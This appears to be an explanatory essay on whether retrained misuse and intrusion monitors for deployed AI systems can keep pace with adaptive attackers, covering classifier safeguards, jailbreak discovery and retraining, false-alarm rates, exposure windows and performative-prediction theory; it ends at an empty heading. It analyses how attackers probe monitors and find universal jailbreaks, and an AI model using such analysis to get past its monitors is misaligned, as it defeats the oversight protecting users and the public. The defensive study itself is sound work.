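# Whether automated monitors of deployed AI systems can keep pace with adaptive adversaries

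## Monitors, adaptive attackers and what keeping pace means

A company that opens its AI system to the public usually runs monitors alongside it. A monitor is an automated classifier that scores a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks what looks like misuse or intrusion. The defender is whoever trains and updates the monitor. Attackers, who want forbidden help or are trying to break in, see which attempts fail, change what they do and try again. The defender then collects the new attempts and trains a new monitor on them. Spam filtering and fraud detection went through the same exchange long before language models.

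When defenders keep retraining a monitor against adaptive attackers, the monitor might eventually stop needing changes, it might cycle through the same versions, or both sides might keep changing while the average damage stays roughly steady. Theorists have proved versions of all three outcomes under different assumptions. Most of the proofs assume that attackers' incentives are fixed and known to the defender, which is often untrue for deployed AI systems.

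### What a monitor reads

Monitoring is one of five current safeguards listed in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The others are filtering training data, training models further to refuse harmful requests, controlling who gets access, and evaluating models before release.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that run at the same time on prompts and outputs, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, block the reply. Repeated flags can lead to a warning or account termination. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an additional, slower layer for detecting help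 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in which stronger classifiers review traffic afterward, without the limits on time and computing cost that apply during a conversation.

Some harm shows only in the history of an account. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing a page or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the request looks the same either way. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a classifier that reduces each interaction to one number loses the pattern across interactions. Their system at Anthropic has a language model summarise each interaction, then summarise the summaries for each user, and passes the worrying cases to human reviewers. They built it for an AI agent that operates a computer, so it has to judge series of actions more than text.

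Monitoring covers two jobs. Misuse detection looks for legitimately signed-in customers who seek help that the rules forbid, and the evidence is in their requests and the system's answers. Intrusion detection looks for people or AI agents that break into a system or subvert it, and the evidence is in logins, commands and changed files. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, belongs with intrusion because the user has done nothing wrong. The two jobs also differ in how defenders get labels for retraining. An intrusion often leaves a compromised machine that investigators can eventually examine, but defenders cannot see what a customer does after getting forbidden help.

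### The retraining loop

The loop starts with a successful attack. Against a language model, this is typically a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

The defender then has to discover the attack. Anthropic relies on its offline classifiers, its own testers, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for anyone who reports a universal jailbreak. Someone then has to label which conversations were real attacks and which only resembled them. A single reported jailbreak provides little training data, so Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the classifier on those as well. The training takes 30 to 40 minutes and the evaluation an hour or two, but putting the new classifier into production can take days. Once it is deployed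 and blocks what used to work, attackers start looking for another way through.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology described how an adversary can repeatedly send test traffic to a detector, note what passes, and work out what the detector accepts. At the same workshop, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University described how his team trains a detector in the laboratory, generates evasions against it, adds them to the training data, and retrains it, repeating the process until a stopping rule applies. The defender sees every attack in the laboratory because it generates them, but the only attacks in a deployed detector's training data are those that somebody noticed.

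### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, models the exchange between a classifier and its adversary as a two-player game. *Adversarial classification* (2018) credits them with the pioneering approach to the problem. They objected that nearly all learning methods assume the classifier has no effect on the data it receives. Some methods allowed the data to change over time, but none allowed for changes caused by the classifier, such as those spammers make in response to a filter.

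In this game, an adversary can alter malicious items but not innocent ones, and each alteration has a cost. The adversary's payoff from an attempt is a fixed gain if the malicious item passes as innocent, minus the cost of altering it. Disguising an item is therefore worthwhile only if the cheapest disguise that works costs less than the gain. The classifier's payoffs penalize blocking a legitimate message much more heavily than missing a piece of spam.

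Dalvi and colleagues tried the game on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. In the simplest setting, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 for each message that got through. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer did nothing and all 481 when the spammer responded to the filter. A filter built to expect that response missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The figure of 93 overstates the defender's strength, because the filter faced exactly the adversary its designers had assumed, with payoffs they knew.

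The spammer's move here is a best response, the choice that does best against what the other side is doing now. The second filter is the defender's best response to that move. Most of the 2004 paper stops after one move by each side. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio later objected to this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016). Dalvi and colleagues did let the game continue in a short final experiment, and the filter's results alternated between two levels without settling.

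A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a simplified version of the game, where each alteration is either possible at unit cost or impossible. They did not think this would help much in practice. Finding the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in the general game the number of strategies grows so fast with the number of features that the computation is infeasible. Equilibrium strategies also assume that the opponent plays optimally, which spammers do not do.

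Their own method also makes a strong assumption, that each side knows all the other's costs and gains. They called this unlikely in practice but thought that rough guesses would be enough. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek challenged the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to get past it. The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains is harder to replace, because a defender has no way to probe what an attacker wants that compares with an attacker's ability to probe a monitor.

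Dritsoula and colleagues model the attacker's payoff as a reward that depends on the attack, minus a fixed cost if the defender detects it. The attacker keeps the reward even when caught, which suits cases where detection comes late. For example, the owner of a malicious app has usually earned something before the store removes it. The defender's payoff is the reverse of the attacker's, less the cost of false alarms. Because false alarms hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker, the game is not zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is not always the other's gain. For this reason, Dritsoula and colleagues consider the usual zero-sum assumption too pessimistic, although their own game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, which let them compute its equilibria.

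It also matters who moves first. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from each attempt but loses 40 if it is detected, and reviewers detect every attack they look at. The attacker then gains on average as long as the chance of review is below 25%. A defender who can credibly announce that reviewers will look at slightly more than a quarter of all traffic, picked at random, deters the attack. If the reviews cost the defender less than the attacks would, this is the commitment (or Stackelberg) solution, which is the defender's best strategy when the attacker sees it and then responds.

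Without the announcement, the arrangement is unstable. If no attacks were coming, the defender would save money by reviewing less, which would make attacking worthwhile again. The Nash equilibrium of the same game therefore contains some attacks, just often enough to make reviewing worth its cost. Game theorists have long studied this as the inspection game, between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

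A deployed monitor is closer to the commitment case, because the defender has to release it first and attackers can then test it at leisure. But the 25% in the example follows directly from the 10 and the 40, so a defender who does not know those two numbers cannot compute it.

### Why the defender cannot simply flag more

Making a monitor more sensitive can catch more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms, which can outnumber the real attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor detects 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 840 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of about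 105 people.

Raising the monitor's sensitivity makes matters worse, because only one more attack a day remains to be caught, while each additional 0.1 percentage points of false positives adds 10,000 false alarms. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arrived at the same order of magnitude for computer networks. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions of ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would learn to ignore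 them. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson admitted that his frequencies were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. He also doubted that even detectors that look for specific, predefined bad behaviour could reach one false alarm in 100,000 while catching half or more of the intrusions.

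Recent measurements of language-model monitors fit this pattern. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, found that it flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts that the testers had deliberately made hard to classify. If 1% of traffic were harmful, a thousand times the rate in the example above, 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories that had any false positives. But ordinary traffic is easier to classify than the test texts, and the sample was too small to estimate the rate in real deployment. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which used language models to judge whether other models were manipulating users, found that the share of correct flags fell sharply once manipulation was down to 5% of cases.

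Developers can partly address the problem of false alarms by stacking safeguards, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence in depth. Suppose a second monitor checks the 10,099 flagged conversations, detects 99% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a handful of reviewers could manage. It is optimistic, though, to assume that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, because a harmless question about toxins will look suspicious to both. A false alarm also does less harm if it leads to a slightly more cautious reply than if it closes the user's account. Developers can't simply ignore the flags, since, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

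Retraining can itself increase false alarms. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of reported jailbreaks, it wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably lower this figure. Still, a defender who responds to each new attack by blocking more broadly will block more legitimate users each time. The 99% in the example was also optimistic because a detection rate covers only the attackers in the test set, not those who have since changed their methods.

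### Four meanings of keeping pace

Keeping pace could mean that retraining no longer changes the monitor. The defender retrains on data shaped by people's responses to the current monitor and gets the same monitor back, which the literature calls performatively stable. Keeping pace could also mean that harm stays bounded on average, however much the monitor changes from week to week. It could mean that attacking is no longer profitable, so that the return on attack (the attackers' total gains divided by their total costs) is below one. Finally, it could mean that the exposure share, the fraction of the time during which there is a working way past the monitor, is small.

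A proof that retraining settles on a stable monitor does not establish how many attacks that monitor will miss. Suppose a monitor flags nothing and its defender labels only what it flags. No attack ever enters the training data, so retraining produces the same monitor, which still catches no attackers. In a less artificial case, attackers disguise themselves so well that even the best available classifier, fitted to the disguised data, misses most of them, and refitting it changes nothing.

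In the repeated spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, the filter never settled, but its results moved between two levels and their average was steady. Whether a steady average is good enough depends on the harm. It is clearly good enough for spam, but if the harm is help with a weapon, one successful attack may outweigh years of low failure rates, and an average over months would not have warned of it.

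Exposure can also be low when attacks are profitable, and high when they lose money. Suppose a way past the monitor costs 100 to find, stays open for one day in a hundred, and is worth 1,000 to someone who needs a single hour. The exposure share is 1% and the return on attack is 10. If a way past is always open, but each use costs the attacker an account worth more than the answer, the exposure share is 100% and attacking loses money. The return on attack also depends on outside prices, so it can change even when the monitor does not. Anthropic commits to tracking whether universal jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere than its bounty pays, since people who find them might then sell them to somebody else. A return below one will deter a fraudster, but it may not deter attackers who aren't motivated by money, such as fanatics.

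### The exposure share as a simple model

Of the four, the exposure share is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that attackers need s days to find a new way past the current monitor, and that defenders need d days to close it. Time then runs in cycles of s + d days. The system is closed for the first s days of each cycle and open for the remaining d, so the exposure share is

d / (s + d).

With s = 7 and d = 3, the share is 30%. If the defender cuts its response time to one day, the share falls to 12.5%. If instead the attackers need only one day and the defender still takes three, the share rises to 75%.

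| | Attackers need 1 day | Attackers need 7 days | Attackers need 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender closes in 1 day | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Defender closes in 3 days | 75% | 30% | 9% |
| Defender closes in 10 days | 91% | 59% | 25% |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times. To hold it at 10%, the defender has to close each hole in a ninth of the time attackers take to find the next. If a new tool makes the attackers' search ten times faster, the defender's whole response has to become ten times faster to keep the share the same.

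In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". In the model above, that is an exposure share of at most 10% to 20%, which requires attackers to take at least four to nine times as long as the defender. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days. For the expectation to hold, attackers would have to take at least four to nine days to find each new jailbreak if fixes take one day, and at least 40 to 90 days if fixes take ten. These times are calculated from Anthropic's estimates rather than measured, and the expectation leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep private.

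The formula rests on several assumptions, and most of them favour the defender. The defender's time, d, starts when the attackers succeed, so it has to include the time before anyone notices. If a fix takes one day but the jailbreak circulates privately for three weeks first, d is 22 days, and against attackers who need seven days the share is 76% rather than 12.5%. Another assumption is that attackers look for one way past the monitor at a time and start the next search only after the defender has closed the last. If they have three independent lines of attack, each open 30% of the time, at least one is open 66% of the time. The formula also treats every fix as permanent.

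If the two times vary at random from cycle to cycle, the formula still gives the long-run share, with the average times in place of s and d. This does not hold if the times trend up or down. Anthropic expects its monitors to become harder to beat, which would increase s, because training against one category of jailbreak has also helped against categories the classifier had not been trained on. Attackers who automate their search reduce s.

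The model also treats every open day alike, so the share of open days can mislead even when the times are right. Three open days in every ten and thirty consecutive open days in every hundred both come to 30%, but an attacker who needs two weeks of continuous help can get it only from the second pattern. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a hypothetical developer might give for its safeguards, gives the example of a developer that allows itself one month to respond to a new risk. A month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, but it may be quick enough if a novice would need months of work. Anthropic relies on the second possibility in its own case. It assumes that a would-be weapon maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says that its assurance is weaker if a short burst of help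 would be enough.

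## When retraining settles on a stable monitor

Whether retraining settles on a stable monitor, one that further retraining would not change, depends mainly on how strongly attackers react to changes in it. If a small change in the monitor changes what they send only slightly, each round of retraining has less to correct than the last. If they react strongly, each correction can make a larger correction necessary.

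In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower to be risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to look better to the bank's model, much as attackers reword requests to get past a monitor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that frequent retraining leads to an equilibrium under certain conditions, although engineers tend to see it as a chore of keeping up with changing data.

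### The response map and its sensitivity

Let θ stand for the monitor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The theory assumes that deploying θ always produces the same distribution of incoming data, D(θ), regardless of when the defender deploys it or what they deployed before. The defender does not need to know how D(θ) depends on θ. They collect data under the current monitor and choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on that data. The loss measures how badly the monitor fits an item. They then deploy the new parameters and repeat.

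Three quantities decide whether the process converges.

Sensitivity, written ε, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the monitor's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to carry the earth to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. With a sensitivity of 0.5, moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most half a unit. Because the bound must hold for every pair of monitors, a single abrupt response anywhere makes ε large.

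The smoothness constant β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. When β is larger, the same shift can move the fitted parameters further, so a large value is bad for the defender, even though the name suggests the opposite.

Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss has around its lowest point. A given pull moves that point only slightly if the loss is shaped like a narrow bowl, but can move it a long way if the loss is shaped like a shallow dish.

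The three combine into one number:

ρ = (sensitivity × smoothness) / strong convexity = εβ/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable monitor from any starting point.

### Why the gap shrinks

The proof compares two monitors, A and B, whose parameters start a distance d apart, to find how far apart they are after the defender retrains each on the data that results from deploying it. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version.

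1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data that arrive under A and under B differ by at most εd.
2. Retraining on B's data gives a new monitor, B′, at the lowest point of the loss for that data, where the slope is zero. On A's data the slope at B′ may not be zero, but smoothness limits it to β times the difference in the data, or βεd.
3. Retraining on A's data gives A′, at the lowest point of the loss for A's data. Strong convexity makes the slope rise by at least γ for every unit of distance from A′. Since the slope at B′ is at most βεd, B′ can be no farther than βεd/γ from A′.
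4. The new monitors are therefore at most ρd apart.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two monitors closer together, so it is a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one monitor, the stable one, unchanged. If B is the stable monitor, B′ is the same as B, so the argument also shows that each round multiplies any other monitor's distance from the stable one by at most ρ.

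The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. Removing 99% of the initial gap takes at most 7 rounds when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9, and about 460 when it is 0.99. If the defender deploys a new monitor every week, those limits are seven weeks, ten months and nearly nine years. A monitor could therefore satisfy the theorem and still not settle while it is in use.

These figures also hold only if the defender sees the whole distribution of traffic. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable monitor, and for this they needed ρ below one half and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. Later results have weaker requirements. In one that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the defender updates the monitor after every sample, and it still converges whenever ρ is below 1, although more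 slowly. Collecting more data between deployments requires more samples overall but fewer deployments, which suits a company that needs days to put a new classifier into production. It also works better when the response is strong. But the samples in all these results come from the true distribution, and a real defender's samples leave out the attacks that nobody noticed.

### The same attackers with weak and strong responses

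Suppose that θ is the weight a monitor gives to one telltale feature of attacks, and z is the weight that would fit the current traffic best. When the monitor ignores the feature, attackers have no reason to hide it and z is 1. As the monitor relies on it more, they hide it more:

z = 1 − ρθ.

Let the loss be ½(θ − z)². Its slope is θ − z, which changes by one unit for each unit of θ or of z, so smoothness and strong convexity are both 1 and the sensitivity is ρ itself. The loss is lowest when θ equals z, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 − ρθ. Starting from a monitor that ignores the feature:

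| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| ρ = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.488 | 1.586 |
| ρ = 1.2, with θ kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With ρ at 0.5, the monitor overshoots in alternate directions, but its distance from the stable value of 2/3 halves each round. With ρ at 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each round. A defender would probably keep the weight between 0 and 1, in which case the monitor alternates between ignoring the feature and relying on it fully.

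The second case also has a stable monitor, at a weight of about 0.45, but the defender keeps overshooting it. The defender could reach it by moving only halfway to the newly fitted weight each time, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and so on. So when ρ is above 1, full retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, but a stable monitor may still exist and be reachable.

### When blocking makes attackers jump

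Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, restated here in terms of attackers, has no stable monitor. Let θ be the monitor's estimate of the probability that a certain type of request is an attack. While θ is below one half, attackers use this type of request, and every such request is an attack. Once θ reaches one half, they abandon it, and none of these requests is an attack. The loss is the squared error.

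If the monitor starts at 0, all the requests are attacks and retraining moves it to 1. The attackers then leave, the next data set contains only innocent requests, and retraining moves the monitor back to 0. Its loss is 1, the maximum, in every round. A monitor fixed at one half would have a loss of 0.25, the lowest available, but retraining would immediately move it to 0 because the attackers would have left and only innocent requests would remain in the data. Sensitivity is not finite here, since an arbitrarily small change in θ around one half can make all the attackers leave or return.

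Real monitors come close to this case. A classifier's score may vary smoothly, but blocking requires a cutoff, and attackers care a great deal about which side of it a request falls on. Perdomo and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their simulation, which uses data about loan applicants, by assuming that applicants care about the predicted probability of default itself. They also assume a penalty that grows with the square of the change an applicant makes, so each applicant's features shift in proportion to the model's parameters. Halving this penalty doubles the sensitivity. Attackers who can get a language model to reword a request with almost no effort would therefore have a very high sensitivity, even without a cutoff.

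Sensitivity describes the whole population of attackers, so individual jumps may average out, because evasion is harder for some attackers than for others and they give up at different points. This averaging helps show that a stable monitor exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani, and by Simon, on whether a public forecast can come true despite people's reactions to it. At least one forecast always can if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

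Variation in attackers' switching points does much more to ensure that a stable monitor exists than to make retraining converge on it. Suppose the switching points range evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. A stable monitor now exists at exactly one half, but ρ is 5 and retraining from 0 still alternates between 0 and 1. To bring ρ below 1, the switching points would have to cover more than the whole range from 0 to 1. Some attackers would then have to avoid a type of request that the monitor scored as perfectly safe, or persist with one that it was certain to flag. Attackers who share a universal jailbreak are likely to have similar switching points, since blocking it affects them all at once. Graded measures, such as instructions that make the model's reply more cautious, probably cause attackers to change their behaviour more gradually than blocking does. Randomising over several monitors can also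 make the change more gradual.

### Monitors built from neural networks

The theorem's requirement of strong convexity also fails for most current monitors, because they are neural networks. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, but a neural network always has several equally good solutions, because swapping two of its internal units along with their connections changes the parameters without changing the function they compute.

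Without the requirement, retraining can fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample in which the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and the parameter must stay between −1 and 1. Retraining jumps back and forth between those two values forever, however small the sensitivity is. They also give counterexamples for losses that are strongly convex but not smooth, and for any ρ of 1 or more.

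One reply is that attackers do not see a monitor's parameters and react only to its output. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) rebuilt the theorem on this basis in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the monitor's output, even when they are not strongly convex in its parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues proved that if the data respond weakly enough to the output, retraining leads to a unique stable set of predictions. The result is exact if averaging any two available monitors gives another available monitor. Neural networks generally lack this property, but retraining still gets close to the stable predictions if the network is flexible enough to approximate the best possible predictions.

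In exchange, the new theorem requires a stronger assumption about the attackers. It measures shifts in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which is finite only if the same kinds of items can occur under every monitor. Attackers may use some kinds more and others less, but they cannot invent a kind that occurs under one monitor and never under another. Mofakhami and colleagues could not keep the earth mover's distance because they found a case in which retraining under that weaker condition alternates between two models forever.

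The main example from Mofakhami and colleagues shows how restrictive the conditions are. People submit posts to a social network, which rejects each one with a probability equal to the monitor's score plus a constant, δ. A rejected user replaces the post with another drawn at random from the same pool. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only if δ is above about 0.67, so even the most harmless post has at least a two-thirds chance of rejection. In tests with small networks on loan data, retraining converged as predicted at δ values of 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, though, the chance of rejection varies only between 90% and 100%, so the network's scores have little influence on the data it receives. Retraining may still converge at values too low for the theorem to apply.

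The example also makes the chance of rejection rise smoothly with the score. Mofakhami and colleagues note that people often react to the decisions that follow from a prediction. That case matters most for a monitor that blocks requests, but they leave it to future work.

### Finding a stable monitor when the response is strong

When ρ is above 1 and ordinary retraining fails, no other algorithm is likely to find a stable monitor efficiently in every case. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable monitor is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1.

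PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but for which nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case. A method is fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is one of the hardest problems in the class. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist, though nobody has proved it impossible.

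The more precision the defender wants, the closer to 1 the difficulty begins. Finding even a roughly stable monitor is hard once ρ exceeds 1 by some constant amount. When ρ is closer to 1, only more precise answers are hard to find, and Anagnostides and colleagues provide a fast algorithm for cases where ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough margin for the precision required. The problem remains hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters, as in the example with the telltale feature, provided there are many parameters.

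A second result covers a defender who can learn about the response only by trying a monitor and seeing what retraining returns. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to find a stable monitor grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, and its setting is closer to that of a company that learns how attackers respond by deploying monitors.

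Both results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for some response maps, which the proofs construct by building other hard problems into the response. There is no particular reason to expect attackers to behave like that. In the example with ρ at 1.2, finding the stable monitor takes one line of algebra. Anagnostides and colleagues also leave open how hard the problem is in ordinary strategic classification, where people change their features at a fixed cost to get a better result from a classifier, and they suspect that it may be easier. They did prove hardness for a version in which the defender also influences the cost of cheating, for instance through audits and penalties. That version is arguably a better description of a company that closes abusers' accounts. Unless PPAD turns out to be easy, the results rule out a fast, general-purpose retraining method that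 is guaranteed to work when responses are strong.

A defender could instead try to force ρ below 1 by penalising large parameters, which makes the loss more strongly convex. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the equilibria worth finding. In the telltale-feature example, adding a penalty of ¼θ² to the loss reduces ρ from 1.2 to 0.8, and retraining then settles at a weight of 0.37. But the weight that best fits the traffic at that point is 0.56, so the defender gets a stable monitor that gives the feature too little weight.

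### Stable monitors that perform badly

A defender can check fairly easily whether a monitor is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's test is to collect data while the monitor is in use, fit a new monitor to that data, and see whether the new one does any better on it. They compare stable monitors to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable monitor always support keeping it, even if a different monitor would do much better once people had responded to it.

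A monitor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after everyone has responded to it. To confirm that a monitor is optimal, the defender would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data that would result from deploying it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this generally means exploring the entire response map, which makes the optimum much harder to find than a stable point.

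Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable monitor and any optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity. So when people barely react, retraining ends up close to the best available monitor.

However, the bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst choice the defender could make. In a numerical version, the model has one parameter, θ, between −10 and 10. The data are always at z = 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz, so ρ is 0.8 and the theorem guarantees convergence. Once the data have responded, the loss is −0.3θ², which is highest at the stable point, θ = 0.

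Suppose the defender starts at θ = 10, with a loss of −30. Retraining changes θ to 8, which would improve the loss to −32 if the data stayed the same. But the data shift in response, and the loss rises to −19.2. The next round moves θ to 6.4 and the loss to about −12.3. Each round lowers the loss on the data in hand but raises it once the data respond. The process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest value possible. In Miller and colleagues' construction, this happens whenever ρ is between one half and 1, and widening the range of θ can make the stable point arbitrarily worse than the best one.

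In this case the data move in the same direction as the model, which is not how evasion usually works. If they moved in the opposite direction by the same amount, the stable point would be the best one. But even when attackers do evade, a good monitor may not be stable under retraining. In the threshold example, the monitor fixed at one half was the best available, and retraining moved away from it. Retraining would also drop the random reviews in the inspection game, because data collected while the reviews deter attacks contain no evidence for keeping them.

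Miller and colleagues also studied searching for the optimum directly. Under an additional condition on how the data respond, a ρ of at most one half ensures that the loss after the response is convex in the parameters, so a defender who keeps making small improvements will not get trapped at an inferior solution. For some simple kinds of response, the loss can be convex at any sensitivity. But the defender has to measure the loss after people have responded. For a monitor, that means testing variants on live traffic, and some variants will let more attacks through. Miller and colleagues' faster alternative is to estimate the response map and then choose the best monitor for that estimate.

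### Anticipating the response

The performatively optimal monitor is the same as the commitment (Stackelberg) solution, since the defender chooses it with the attackers' response in mind. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) introduced a method for training spam filters this way, called the Stackelberg prediction game, nearly a decade before the work on performative prediction.

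They treat everyone who sends email as a single player, who wants messages to get low spam scores but is penalized for altering them. The defender solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to work out how the sender would best alter the messages in response to a given filter, and the outer problem is to choose the filter that does best against those altered messages. Problems of this form are NP-hard in general, even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, so again a fast method for every case is unlikely.

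Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by assuming that the sender can change a message's features freely, with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance moved. The sender's best response is then to move every message in the direction that lowers its spam score fastest. Only the size of the move is left to work out, and a standard solver can handle the combined problem, although it may find a solution that is best only among nearby ones. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) covers the special case where both sides' losses are squared errors.

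Brückner and Scheffer tested the method on four collections of email, the largest with 169,612 messages received between 2007 and 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones, split into 20 successive periods. Across all periods and collections, their best version did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method that ignores the adversary, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against an earlier method based on the Nash equilibrium, in which both sides choose at the same time, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. The gains were small in a collection that covered only about three months, and they shrank as the filters received more training data.

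This is decent evidence that planning for an adversary makes a filter last longer. But it does not test the game itself, because the spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones in the experiment.

A defender needs a lot of information to compute the Stackelberg solution. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) says the defender is assumed to have perfect information about the adversary's costs and possible actions. The defender must also assume that the adversary responds rationally. Repeated retraining requires none of this, because it uses only the data that arrive. If sensitivity is low, Perdomo and colleagues' results imply that the stable monitor is close to the Stackelberg solution in both parameters and loss, so a defender can get most of the benefit of anticipating attackers without knowing their payoffs. When attackers react strongly, retraining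 no longer reliably provides that benefit, and knowing their payoffs becomes much more valuable.

Brückner and Scheffer did not know spammers' costs either. They gave every message equal importance and chose the cost of alterations by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on training emails they had set aside. The model's predictions depended heavily on this value. At the lowest cost they reported, the model predicted that a spammer would add about 15 words to each message and delete about 18. At the highest, it predicted fewer than one of each.

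## When retraining cycles

Suppose an attacker can get into a system by two routes, A and B, and the defender can tune the monitor to only one of them at a time. An attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the tuned route and 0.8 on the other. Each success is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender. The defender always retunes the monitor to the route of the last attack, and the attacker checks which route the monitor is tuned to before choosing one.

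If the monitor starts on A, the attacker uses B and gains 0.8 on average. The defender retunes to B, so the attacker switches to A and gains 0.8 again. The monitor alternates between A and B for as long as the game lasts, and the defender loses an average of 0.8 in every round, the same as if it had never retuned.

This game has no stable monitor, because tuning it to one route makes attackers switch to the other, and the monitor must then be retuned. As in the threshold example, attackers switch all at once, so ρ cannot be below 1.

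The loss of 0.8 depends on attackers switching immediately. Suppose instead that switching takes them s days and retuning then takes the defender d days, as in the exposure-share model. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the average loss per attack is

(0.1s + 0.8d) / (s + d).

If attackers take seven days to switch (s = 7) and the defender takes three to retune (d = 3), the defender's loss is 0.31. If attackers need only one day, it rises to about 0.63. A defender who chose the tuning by a hidden coin toss before each attack would lose 0.45, so cycling loses less than the coin toss as long as attackers take longer to switch than the defender takes to retune.

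### Adversarial training

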